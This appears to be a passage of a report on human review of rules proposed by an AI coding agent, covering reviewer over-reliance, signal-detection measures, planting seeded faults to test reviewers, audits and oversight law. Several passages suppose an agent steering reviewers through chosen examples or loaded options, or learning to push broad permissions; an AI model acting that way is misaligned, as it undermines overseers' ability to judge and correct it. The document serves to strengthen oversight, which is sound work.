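The company also has to label provisional rules as unreviewed. Otherwise a later reviewer, or the agent itself, could mistake a lack of objections for approval. If provisional restrictions pile up, they will interrupt people so often that granting a broad permission looks attractive.

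A rule that permits actions needs stronger support because its mistakes are easy to miss. Before approving one, a reviewer should at least see the most harmful action it would allow and a narrower alternative.

### Concrete cases instead of rule text

Reviewers find it hard to judge a general statement, partly because they seldom think of a case that would break it, but the agent can supply one. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) studied this approach in TiCoder, which asks users whether particular inputs should give particular results, in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*.

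TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and several tests. It runs every test on every program, then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user says whether the test's result is right, wrong or undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that don't match the answer. If three of six programs pass the test and three fail it, an answer of "right" or "wrong" eliminates three.

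Fifteen programmers each did three tasks. In one, they looked for the correct program, if there was one, among five suggestions. In another, they first judged whether two tests were right or wrong, and in the third, they supplied the tests' results themselves. The arrangement differed for each participant so that no version always had the easiest task.

| How the assistant asked | Correct final answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
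|---|---|---|---|
| No test questions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| "Should this test pass?" | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| "What should the result be?" | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the one from 40% to 64% wasn't. The differences in time could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the questions slowed people down. Some of the benefit came from the computer, which used correct answers to remove one or two of the five programs before participants examined them.

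One task shows a weakness of asking people to judge a result. The program had to find the smallest missing number in a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Every participant who was asked whether the result should be 0 agreed. When the assistant left the result blank, half of the participants wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that some of those who agreed with 0 might therefore also have agreed with 3. In a different task, however, the assistant proposed wrong results, and every participant rejected them.

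A single wrong answer eliminates every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider an option to skip the question essential. When they replaced the users with a computer that always answered correctly, five answers raised the accuracy of the generated code by about 46 percentage points, which shows how much the method depends on good answers.

Concrete cases also let people judge a proposed rule without reading any code, though the experiment didn't test this advantage. Instead of stating C, the agent can ask, "A customer buys a $100 item with a $20 voucher, and tax is 10%. Should the customer pay $88 or $90?" A developer who doesn't know the answer can forward the question to an accountant.

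Two kinds of case are especially useful. A case that the rule forbids, such as a nine-digit order number for B, tests whether the rule is too strict. A case that the rule allows tests whether it is too weak. For example, two refunds of $60 on a $100 purchase would show that A needs another rule alongside it. These cases test what Lahiri calls soundness, which means that a specification doesn't reject correct behaviour, and completeness, which means that it rejects incorrect behaviour.

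An agent that chooses the cases can still influence the human's answer. If it illustrates D with three harmless test scripts, D will look safer than it is. A separate program should therefore search for harmful commands that a permitting rule would allow. Choosing good cases also takes a lot of computation in large systems. Lahiri lists this as an open problem, because TiCoder has to generate many plausible programs to find where they differ. Lahiri would rank questions by how many bugs the answers are likely to prevent.

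### A choice between rival rules

TiCoder detects an ambiguity only when its candidate programs disagree, and language models often make the same guess. A teaching example from the University of Texas at Austin, *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, had six agents build a rate limiter, which stops a client from making too many requests. Each client has a balance of tokens, and each request uses some of them. The description didn't define what should happen if a request uses zero tokens, a negative number, or more than a client can ever hold.

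All six agents allowed requests with a cost of zero. Five allowed a request with a cost of −1, which in four of the programs raised the client's balance above the maximum. Five told a client whose request could never fit to try again later. All of these answers were wrong under the course's intended rules. Because all six agents agreed on the zero-cost request, a human consulted only about disagreements would never have been asked about it.

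The course addresses this by having the agent list the unusual cases and possible behaviours, with an instruction that includes "Do not choose product policy." For a request that is too large, the developer can choose to return an error, give a time to try again, or tell the client never to retry. The agent then turns the chosen policy into code and tests, and reports any conflicts. In the example, the developer chooses "never retry", and the agent finds another program that still expects a retry time.

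This way of asking fits C well. Every program that an agent derives from the billing code will apply discounts after tax, so the agent has to construct the opposite rule deliberately. The reviewer then sees "before tax" and "after tax" side by side and has to choose between them, rather than approve the only rule shown. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend offering alternatives at consequential steps.

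The evidence for offering people a choice between rules is indirect. The slides describe a procedure but don't measure whether people choose better with it. Survey research shows that people answer differently when a question names an alternative, and the agenda-setter model explains why a second option reduces the proposer's power, but neither involved rules for software.

The agent also still chooses which options the reviewer sees. It could surround D with two absurd alternatives, or leave out the option the company would want. The options should therefore include "something else" and "I don't know", and the agent shouldn't mark one as recommended if the point is to learn what the company intends. If a reviewer picks "I don't know", the company learns that somebody else has to answer.

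### The reviewer's own answer first

People find it hard to think independently of a suggestion once they have seen it. One remedy is to have them answer before they see it. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a request so that people have to think before they can continue.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that contained less. A simulated AI offered advice that was correct 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants either answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

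When the advice misidentified the ingredient, the results were as follows.

| Version | Followed the wrong advice | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people who never saw the wrong advice still did much better. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so answering first wasn't shown to work better than a 30-second wait.

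Across all the questions, including those where the advice was correct, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped when the advice was wrong, it must have hurt when the advice was correct. In the calculation above, forcing raises both h and f. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a permission, where a wrong approval can do serious harm, but not for a minor restriction.

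Participants also found the forcing versions more complex. When the advice was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses the approval screen its developers prefer may therefore let more mistakes through. The benefit of the forcing designs was less consistent among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work.

A more recent experiment is closer to the case of proposed rules because it involved plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and the draft that followed from it. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving their final judgement, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps. Another had to pick the most critical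 step and consider the effect of changing it. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who answered the "what if" question. But neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed", and doing both exercises brought no clear benefit. In one analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, people asked about assumptions even had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback, compared with those who had no exercise. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" question more helpful.

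Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduces over-reliance, but their data support this only relative to the other question. The experiment gives little reason to add a reflective question to every proposal. People already reject plans much more often than commands, so the exercises may also have had less inattention to correct.

The case for asking the reviewer first is somewhat stronger when the reviewer's answer contains a fact the agent lacks. Before showing its four proposals, the billing agent could ask, "What limits should apply to refunds?" A manager who replies, "Never more than the customer paid in total," has supplied the rule the agent left out. A developer who can't say whether discounts come before or after tax discovers that gap before reading a confident statement about it. Reviewers wouldn't tolerate being asked about fifty rules this way, so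 the company would have to reserve these questions for the few rules where a mistake is expensive.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An agent can usually explain its proposals with almost no effort, but reading an explanation takes work and may not help. Comments didn't make Kaufman and Murali's participants more accurate. A possible reason comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of accepting the answer. If checking an explanation is about as much work as the task itself, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

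They tested this in five experiments, in which 731 people used a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance because checking a proposed route was much easier than finding one. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it more, and so did a larger payment for correct answers. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations for hard mazes than for easy ones.

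The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no such effect, perhaps because some of the errors took specialist knowledge to recognise. Extra effort is enough to check a route through a maze, but a developer can't work out what a tax policy says just by trying harder.

So the best explanation of a proposed rule replaces a long check with a short one. For A, that could be a link to the sentence in the refund policy that sets the limit. For D, it could be a list of the most harmful commands the rule would allow. Three paragraphs on why D would save time would give the reviewer more to read without making the rule easier to check.

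The explanation also has to address the right question. An agent could justify C by pointing to the line of code that applies the discount. The reviewer could confirm this in seconds without learning anything about what the company intended. Making the wrong check easier may do harm, because it leaves the reviewer feeling that they have verified the rule.

### Checking that the reviewer has understood

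A company could also count an approval only if the developer correctly answers a question about the rule. For D, the question might be, "Under this rule, would the agent have to ask before running a script that deletes customer records?" A developer who answers yes has misunderstood D. Software can mark the answer by comparing the command with the rule, so nobody needs to decide what the right policy is.

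The evidence for such comprehension checks is indirect. In the TiCoder study, everyone agreed with a result when half of the people who had to work it out themselves got it wrong, so agreement can hide a misunderstanding that a question would reveal. The reflective questions in Ghosh and colleagues' study had no right answers, so they couldn't show whether anyone had understood the plan. The "reasoning probes" that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, such as asking what an approval assumes, have the same limitation.

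A comprehension check would help most with rules that permit actions, where the danger is in what the text covers. It can't show that a rule is right, so it wouldn't help with C. The check also adds a step to each approval, and people would soon pass it by habit if the correct answer were always the same.

### From a company document to rules

Amazon sells a system that combines several of these ideas. Its Automated Reasoning policies check a chatbot's answers against formal rules drawn from a company's documents, such as a handbook on leave. The rules apply to answers rather than to an agent's actions, but the process of turning a document into reviewed rules is similar.

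AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* tells the user to start with a document that states clear conditions and outcomes, such as "Refund requests must be submitted within 30 days of purchase" rather than "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis". If the document is long or vague, the guide suggests having a language model rewrite it first. The model should quote the source of each rule, rate its confidence, and separate what the document states from its own inferences. It should also list any ambiguities so that someone can resolve them before they become rules.

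The system then translates the text into variables and formal rules. A variable might record how many months someone has worked at the company, and a rule might use it to decide who can take parental leave. AWS advises the user to check the result for variables that mean the same thing, rules that contradict each other, and conditional statements that the system has made unconditional. An error of the last kind could make everyone eligible for leave.

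A fidelity report divides the source document into numbered statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced these links in February. Reviewers can use them to find rules with no supporting statement, which the system may have invented, and statements with no rule, which it may have left out. AWS recommends showing the report to the people who wrote the document, since they can check it without reading formal logic.

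A reviewer can easily miss a small difference between a formal rule and its source, even when comparing them side by side. One sentence in the guide grants parental leave to full-time employees with "at least 12 months" of service. A sample formal rule later in the guide requires more than 12 months. The guide doesn't present the rule as a translation of that sentence, but if it were one, an employee with exactly 12 months of service would lose the leave. A scenario about such an employee would make the difference obvious.

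AWS also offers to generate tests for a policy, which can show a reviewer such scenarios. If a test gives the wrong outcome, the user corrects the rule and can generate a new fidelity report. AWS recommends starting with a small part of the document and testing it before adding more. The reviewer then checks only a few related rules at a time.

Under this process, a written refund policy could support proposal A for the billing repository. Proposals B and C would have no supporting statement, because they came from the order records and the code.

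All of this depends on an accurate, up-to-date document. The fidelity scores also come from an automated comparison, so a low score is a useful warning, but a high one doesn't prove that the rule is right. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for the system, but that figure measures how well it recognises correct answers from a language model, not how often reviewers catch a wrong rule.

### Rewriting the requests for B and D

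In its original form, the request for B is "An order number has eight digits. Confirm?" The agent should ask about B only if it is about to write something that depends on the length, such as a new order form. It could then ask:

> The new order form needs a rule for valid order numbers. Every number on file has eight digits, but numbering started at 10,000,000 and goes up by one each time. No company document sets a length.
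>
> After order 99,999,999, what should happen?
>
> - The next order gets the number 100,000,000, and the form accepts it.
> - Numbering starts again from a lower number.
> - Something else: ______
> - I don't know. Ask: ______

In the request, the agent replaces the general statement with the one case that matters and says that its evidence comes only from existing orders. If the reviewer chooses the first answer, the agent drops B. If the company wants eight digits, the second answer shows that it also needs a plan for reusing numbers, which would have stayed hidden if the reviewer had simply approved B.

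An agent doesn't need much insight to write this question, because a program can take any rule with a limit and find the nearest value on the other side of that limit. Some of the resulting questions may be silly, such as whether a refund could be one cent more than the charge, but those take only a few seconds to answer.

The original request for D is "Any command that starts with 'python' may run without asking. Confirm?" By the earlier calculation, the agent shouldn't make this request at all, so D doesn't appear among the options in the new version. Suppose the log shows that most of the approved Python commands ran the same test script:

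> Last month you approved 50 Python commands. Of these, 46 ran the test script run_tests.py.
>
> What may run without asking from now on?
>
> - Nothing new. Keep asking each time.
> - Only run_tests.py, for any part of the billing code, with no access to customer data. This permission ends after 90 days, or as soon as anyone changes the script.
> - A different command: ______
>
> If you chose a permission and the agent then edited run_tests.py, would it still have to ask before running the script?

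The option to keep asking comes first, so a hurried reviewer who picks the top line grants nothing. The second option removes most of the interruptions, so there is little reason to want D. The second option's limits also address the risk that the agent edits the script and then runs it. Software has to enforce those limits, including the one on customer data.

The last question has a correct answer. For the second option, it is yes, because editing the script ends the permission. If the reviewer answers no, the software doesn't activate the permission and shows what would happen after an edit. For a permission that the reviewer typed in, the software works out the correct answer from that text, so the answer can vary.

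These versions take longer to answer than a yes/no prompt, perhaps a minute each. The request for D would still save time, because the narrow permission replaces about 46 prompts a month. The request for B saves no prompts. It is worth a minute only because the agent is about to build a form that could reject valid orders without the human's answer.

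## How to measure whether approval still filters anything

A company can easily measure how many proposals its reviewers accept, how long they take and how much they rewrite. None of these figures alone shows whether reviewers reject wrong rules more often than sound ones.

### What the logs leave out

A careful reviewer and one who rejects at random can have the same approval rate, and the rate also changes with the quality of the proposals. If 80 of 100 proposed rules are sound, a reviewer who rejects 49% of unsound rules and 26% of sound ones, the rates in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, approves about 69. If the agent improves until 95 are sound, the same reviewer approves about 73. A manager watching only the approval rate might conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

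A quota for rejections doesn't ensure that approval filters anything, because a developer who has to reject 20% of proposals can meet it by rejecting every fifth one. Regulators have advised that human reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation (Data Protection Report, 2019), but Green (2021) objects in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people who override algorithms tend to make the results worse.

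Time spent is also a weak measure, since a developer can spend a long time studying Proposal C, the rule that applies discounts after tax, and still approve it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns instead, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't grow as the agent's work becomes more complex. They would also track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns are useful warnings, but review times can also fall because reviewers become more skilled.

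Edits at least show that somebody engaged with the text. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a case in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that when clinicians revise AI-drafted replies to patients, researchers often measure edit distance, the amount of text changed. But edit distance is a poor guide to an edit's value. A reviewer can correct C by changing "after" to "before", while rewording it as "Tax comes first, then any discount" changes most of the sentence without fixing the error.

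### Separating judgement from caution

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people distinguish two things and how readily they give one answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends it for studying human oversight, because accuracy and agreement rates can hide a change in how much evidence people want before deciding.

Imagine that each proposal arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong rules arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects any proposal that arouses more than a certain amount. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the reviewer's threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With h as the catch rate and f as the false rejection rate, the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*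 (2026) become:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the average programmer in the experiment, z(49%) is −0.025 and z(26%) is −0.643. These values give a d′ of 0.62 and a c of 0.33.

A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell wrong rules from sound ones. At 0.62, the theory predicts that a reviewer shown one of each together would identify the wrong rule 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positive c means the reviewer leans towards acceptance.

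| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average programmer in the experiment | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| The same programmer, but stricter | 74% | 51% | 0.62 | −0.33 |
| Hypothetical owner of the code | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Someone who rejects 10% at random | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.28 |

The second row shows what could happen if a manager told the programmer to be tougher. The programmer gets no better at telling wrong rules from sound ones. They catch 74% of the wrong rules instead of 49%, but also reject about 41 of the 80 sound rules instead of 21. The owner catches almost the same share of wrong rules while rejecting only 8 sound ones.

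Rejecting more can still be sensible for a permission like Proposal D, which lets the agent run any Python command, but the company shouldn't mistake the extra caution for better judgement.

Comparing approval screens by catch rate alone could be misleading. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns language models that check other AI systems' work, hypothesizes that longer records of that work make the checker reject more without necessarily detecting errors better. If people reacted the same way to an agent's long justifications, the justifications could raise the catch rate just by making reviewers reject more proposals, good and bad alike.

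A single d′ can also hide a kind of error that a developer can barely detect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats detecting relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring. Nothing in the billing code reveals that C is wrong, so a developer who spots most rules like B, the eight-digit order number, may have a d′ near zero for rules like C. A company should calculate the figures separately for each kind of error.

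### Planting wrong rules

These calculations require proposals that the company already knows to be right or wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices. They don't explain how to do this for proposed rules, but the main steps follow from what the test has to measure.

The simplest way to build a seeded fault is to alter a sound rule. "A refund never exceeds the original charge" could become "A refund never exceeds the price before tax", which would stop customers from getting their tax back. A permission for one test script could become a permission for every script in its folder. Wrong rules that reviewers approved in the past make even better seeded faults, because at least one reviewer has already missed the error.

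Each seed should come with the kind of evidence the agent normally supplies, because missing evidence will reveal that it is a test. Before planting a seed, someone who knows the company's policy should confirm that the rule is wrong and that the reviewer could find this out from a document or a colleague. If the reviewer answers "I don't know, ask the accountant", that should count as a catch.

Testing the reviewer with wrong rules measures only the catch rate. To measure false rejections, the company also needs proposals that someone has carefully verified as sound. To test for omissions, it can leave out a rule it knows it needs, such as a limit on the total refunded per order, and see whether the reviewer asks for it.

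Planting too many seeds distorts the result, because people find errors more easily when errors are common. If 20 to 50 of every 100 real proposals are wrong, one seed among every 20 proposals hardly changes how common errors are. But dangerous permissions may be rare, so planting them could make reviewers more alert to them than usual. At this rate, a team that receives 200 proposals a month would see ten seeds and, at two minutes each, spend 20 minutes reviewing them.

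An approved seed must never take effect, just as the planted command in Anthropic's experiment could never run. The company can keep a list of seeded rules that neither the agent nor the reviewers can read. The software then activates a rule only after confirming that it isn't on the list, and activates nothing if the list is unavailable.

The company should reveal each seed as soon as the reviewer answers, before anyone relies on the rule. It should also keep that answer out of the agent's approval log. Otherwise, the agent could learn from an approved seed that the company accepts broad permissions.

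### How many seeds are enough

A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100, the interval narrows to between 40% and 60%.

Suppose the same reviewer also rejects 5 of 20 sound proposals. The estimated d′ is 0.67, but its approximate interval runs from −0.1 to 1.5, which includes zero, so the company can't rule out that the reviewer rejects at random. With 60 proposals of each kind and the same rejection rates, the interval would run from 0.2 to 1.1, which would be fair evidence that the review filters something.

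Detecting a decline also takes many seeds. For an 80% chance of noticing that a catch rate has fallen from 50% to 25%, a company needs about 58 seeds before the fall and 58 after it. At ten seeds a month, each set would take the team nearly six months.

A small test can still expose a severe failure. If a reviewer catches none of 20 seeds, the upper end of the interval for the catch rate is 17%, which is low enough to justify action. Most companies, though, will have too few seeds to rank individual developers, so it makes more sense to assess the team or the approval screen.

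### Planted threats at airports

Airports have made this kind of test routine. A threat image projection system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It then shows the security officer whether they found the threat and records the result. Many countries require such systems, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules also require officers who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

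The planted images are meant to improve detection as well as measure it. Real threats are so rare that officers become less inclined to report one, which is a shift in c. With the planted images, officers see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise almost never receive.

At the European airport in the study, officers detected 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, they considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic (adjusted for how the sample was drawn). Some weapons appeared to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of images with a bag.

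Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how well officers detect real threats. They still consider the scores useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on planted images also do better on a certification test. One remedy they describe is combining bags and threats in advance, so somebody can check each image before using it.

A company can apply the same check to seeded rules, since it doesn't have to generate them automatically. However, the airport's detection rate can't be used to predict how well reviewers of rules might do, because a weapon is visible in the image, while the evidence against a rule may be in a policy the reviewer has never read.

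### What reviewers might object to

Developers may reasonably see seeded faults as surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. A company could also report only team results, and would lose little by doing so because the individual figures would usually be too imprecise to use.

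Rewarding reviewers for good scores would also make the scores less reliable, because reviewers would have a reason to aim for the score itself (Goodhart's law). A reviewer could catch every seed by rejecting everything, though this would show up in the false rejection rate. It is harder to detect when reviewers have learned to recognise the seeds. Airport officers sometimes identify planted images because they look artificial, and developers could learn that seeds never refer to a current task.

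Secret tests could also damage trust in the agent or the employer. Telling developers in advance that some proposals are false should reduce resentment, and the warning may make them read more carefully. That helps if the testing continues, but a single announced test will probably overestimate how well developers review proposals day to day.

Seeds may also be easier to spot than real errors, as they seem to be at airports. Reviewers who miss most of the seeds are therefore unlikely to catch many subtle mistakes, but reviewers who catch them might still miss C.

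### Auditing rules after approval

A delayed audit re-examines real decisions instead of using artificial errors. Some months after a review, the company draws a random sample of approved and rejected proposals. Someone who knows the company's intentions better than the original reviewer, such as an accountant for tax rules, judges each proposal without seeing the original decision. The auditor should ask whether the rule was right at the time, because a sound rule can become wrong later.

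An audit has to include rejected proposals as well as approved ones, because the review has filtered nothing if both groups contain the same share of unsound rules. If 80 of 100 proposals are sound and the reviewer performs like the average programmer, about 15% of the approved rules and 32% of the rejected ones will be unsound. The audit also needs a large sample. With 30 proposals from each group, the auditor would expect to find four or five unsound rules among the approved and nine or ten among the rejected, a difference that could still be due to chance.

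After each incident, the company should also check whether an approved rule contributed to it. This takes less work than a full audit, but it finds only mistakes that cause visible trouble. B and D could both cause obvious failures, but C might never be discovered, because few customers would notice a $2 overcharge. A lack of incidents is therefore weak evidence that reviewers approved the right rules.

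### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Sterz and colleagues explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The paper criticises this list for mixing a very specific demand, a stop button, with vague ones such as understanding the system. Article 14 sets no minimum share of problems that overseers must catch.

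It also doesn't apply yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk obligations in an amendment that, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the standalone systems. An agent that only maintains billing software would usually fall outside these categories.

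UK data protection law applies a different test to significant decisions about people. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Under draft ICO guidance, the human should be able to change the outcome, have the authority and training to do so, and consider the relevant information. These conditions apply to every decision, so checking only a few isn't enough.

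Approving a rule once may not count as human involvement in the decisions made under it. Suppose an agent proposes refusing credit to customers whose behaviour gives them a low score, and a manager approves the rule. The software would then evaluate each customer with no human involved. The ICO treats the automatic refusal of an online credit application as significant, and it doesn't count designing a system as involvement in its later decisions, so the manager's approval probably wouldn't count either. The ICO's payment-card example is different because the software only applies the rule and doesn't evaluate anyone.

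The ICO's criteria concern whether a person can influence the outcome, but someone who rejects proposals at random influences it too. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, which is closer to what d′ measures. By that definition, a reviewer with a d′ of zero provides no meaningful oversight, however many proposals they reject. The document isn't a legal interpretation, though, so a company can't treat a good test score as proof of compliance.

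### Could oversight excuse a bad system?

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that these policies can do harm. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies require. The policies nevertheless make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to the people operating them. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

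A company could do the same with proposed rules. It might defend a careless agent by saying that a developer approves every rule, then blame that developer when D leads to a deleted database. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for oversight, since they decide what users can inspect and how much time users have.

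Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight, but their account also counts against blaming the developer. Three of their conditions for effective oversight (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) are also their conditions for moral responsibility. So a developer who couldn't have learned the company's tax policy would not be morally responsible for failing to stop C. The conditions also help explain a poor test result. If reviewers miss seeds because they can't see the relevant policy, the company should give them access to it, whereas exhausted reviewers need fewer proposals or more rest.

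But Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough, and a company could claim to meet their conditions without measuring anything. Green would require evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before it is adopted. He proposes testing this first with laypeople and then with the professionals who will use the algorithm, and monitoring after adoption. His evidence mostly concerns predictions about people. Reviewers may do better with rules they can check against a document, but that needs testing.

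Green also warns that better oversight can make it harder to argue against using a system at all. A team might catch 90% of seeded faults and still have no good reason to give an agent access to customer data. The test measures how well the team reviews proposals. The company's managers decide whether to give the agent access, and they should have to justify that decision separately.
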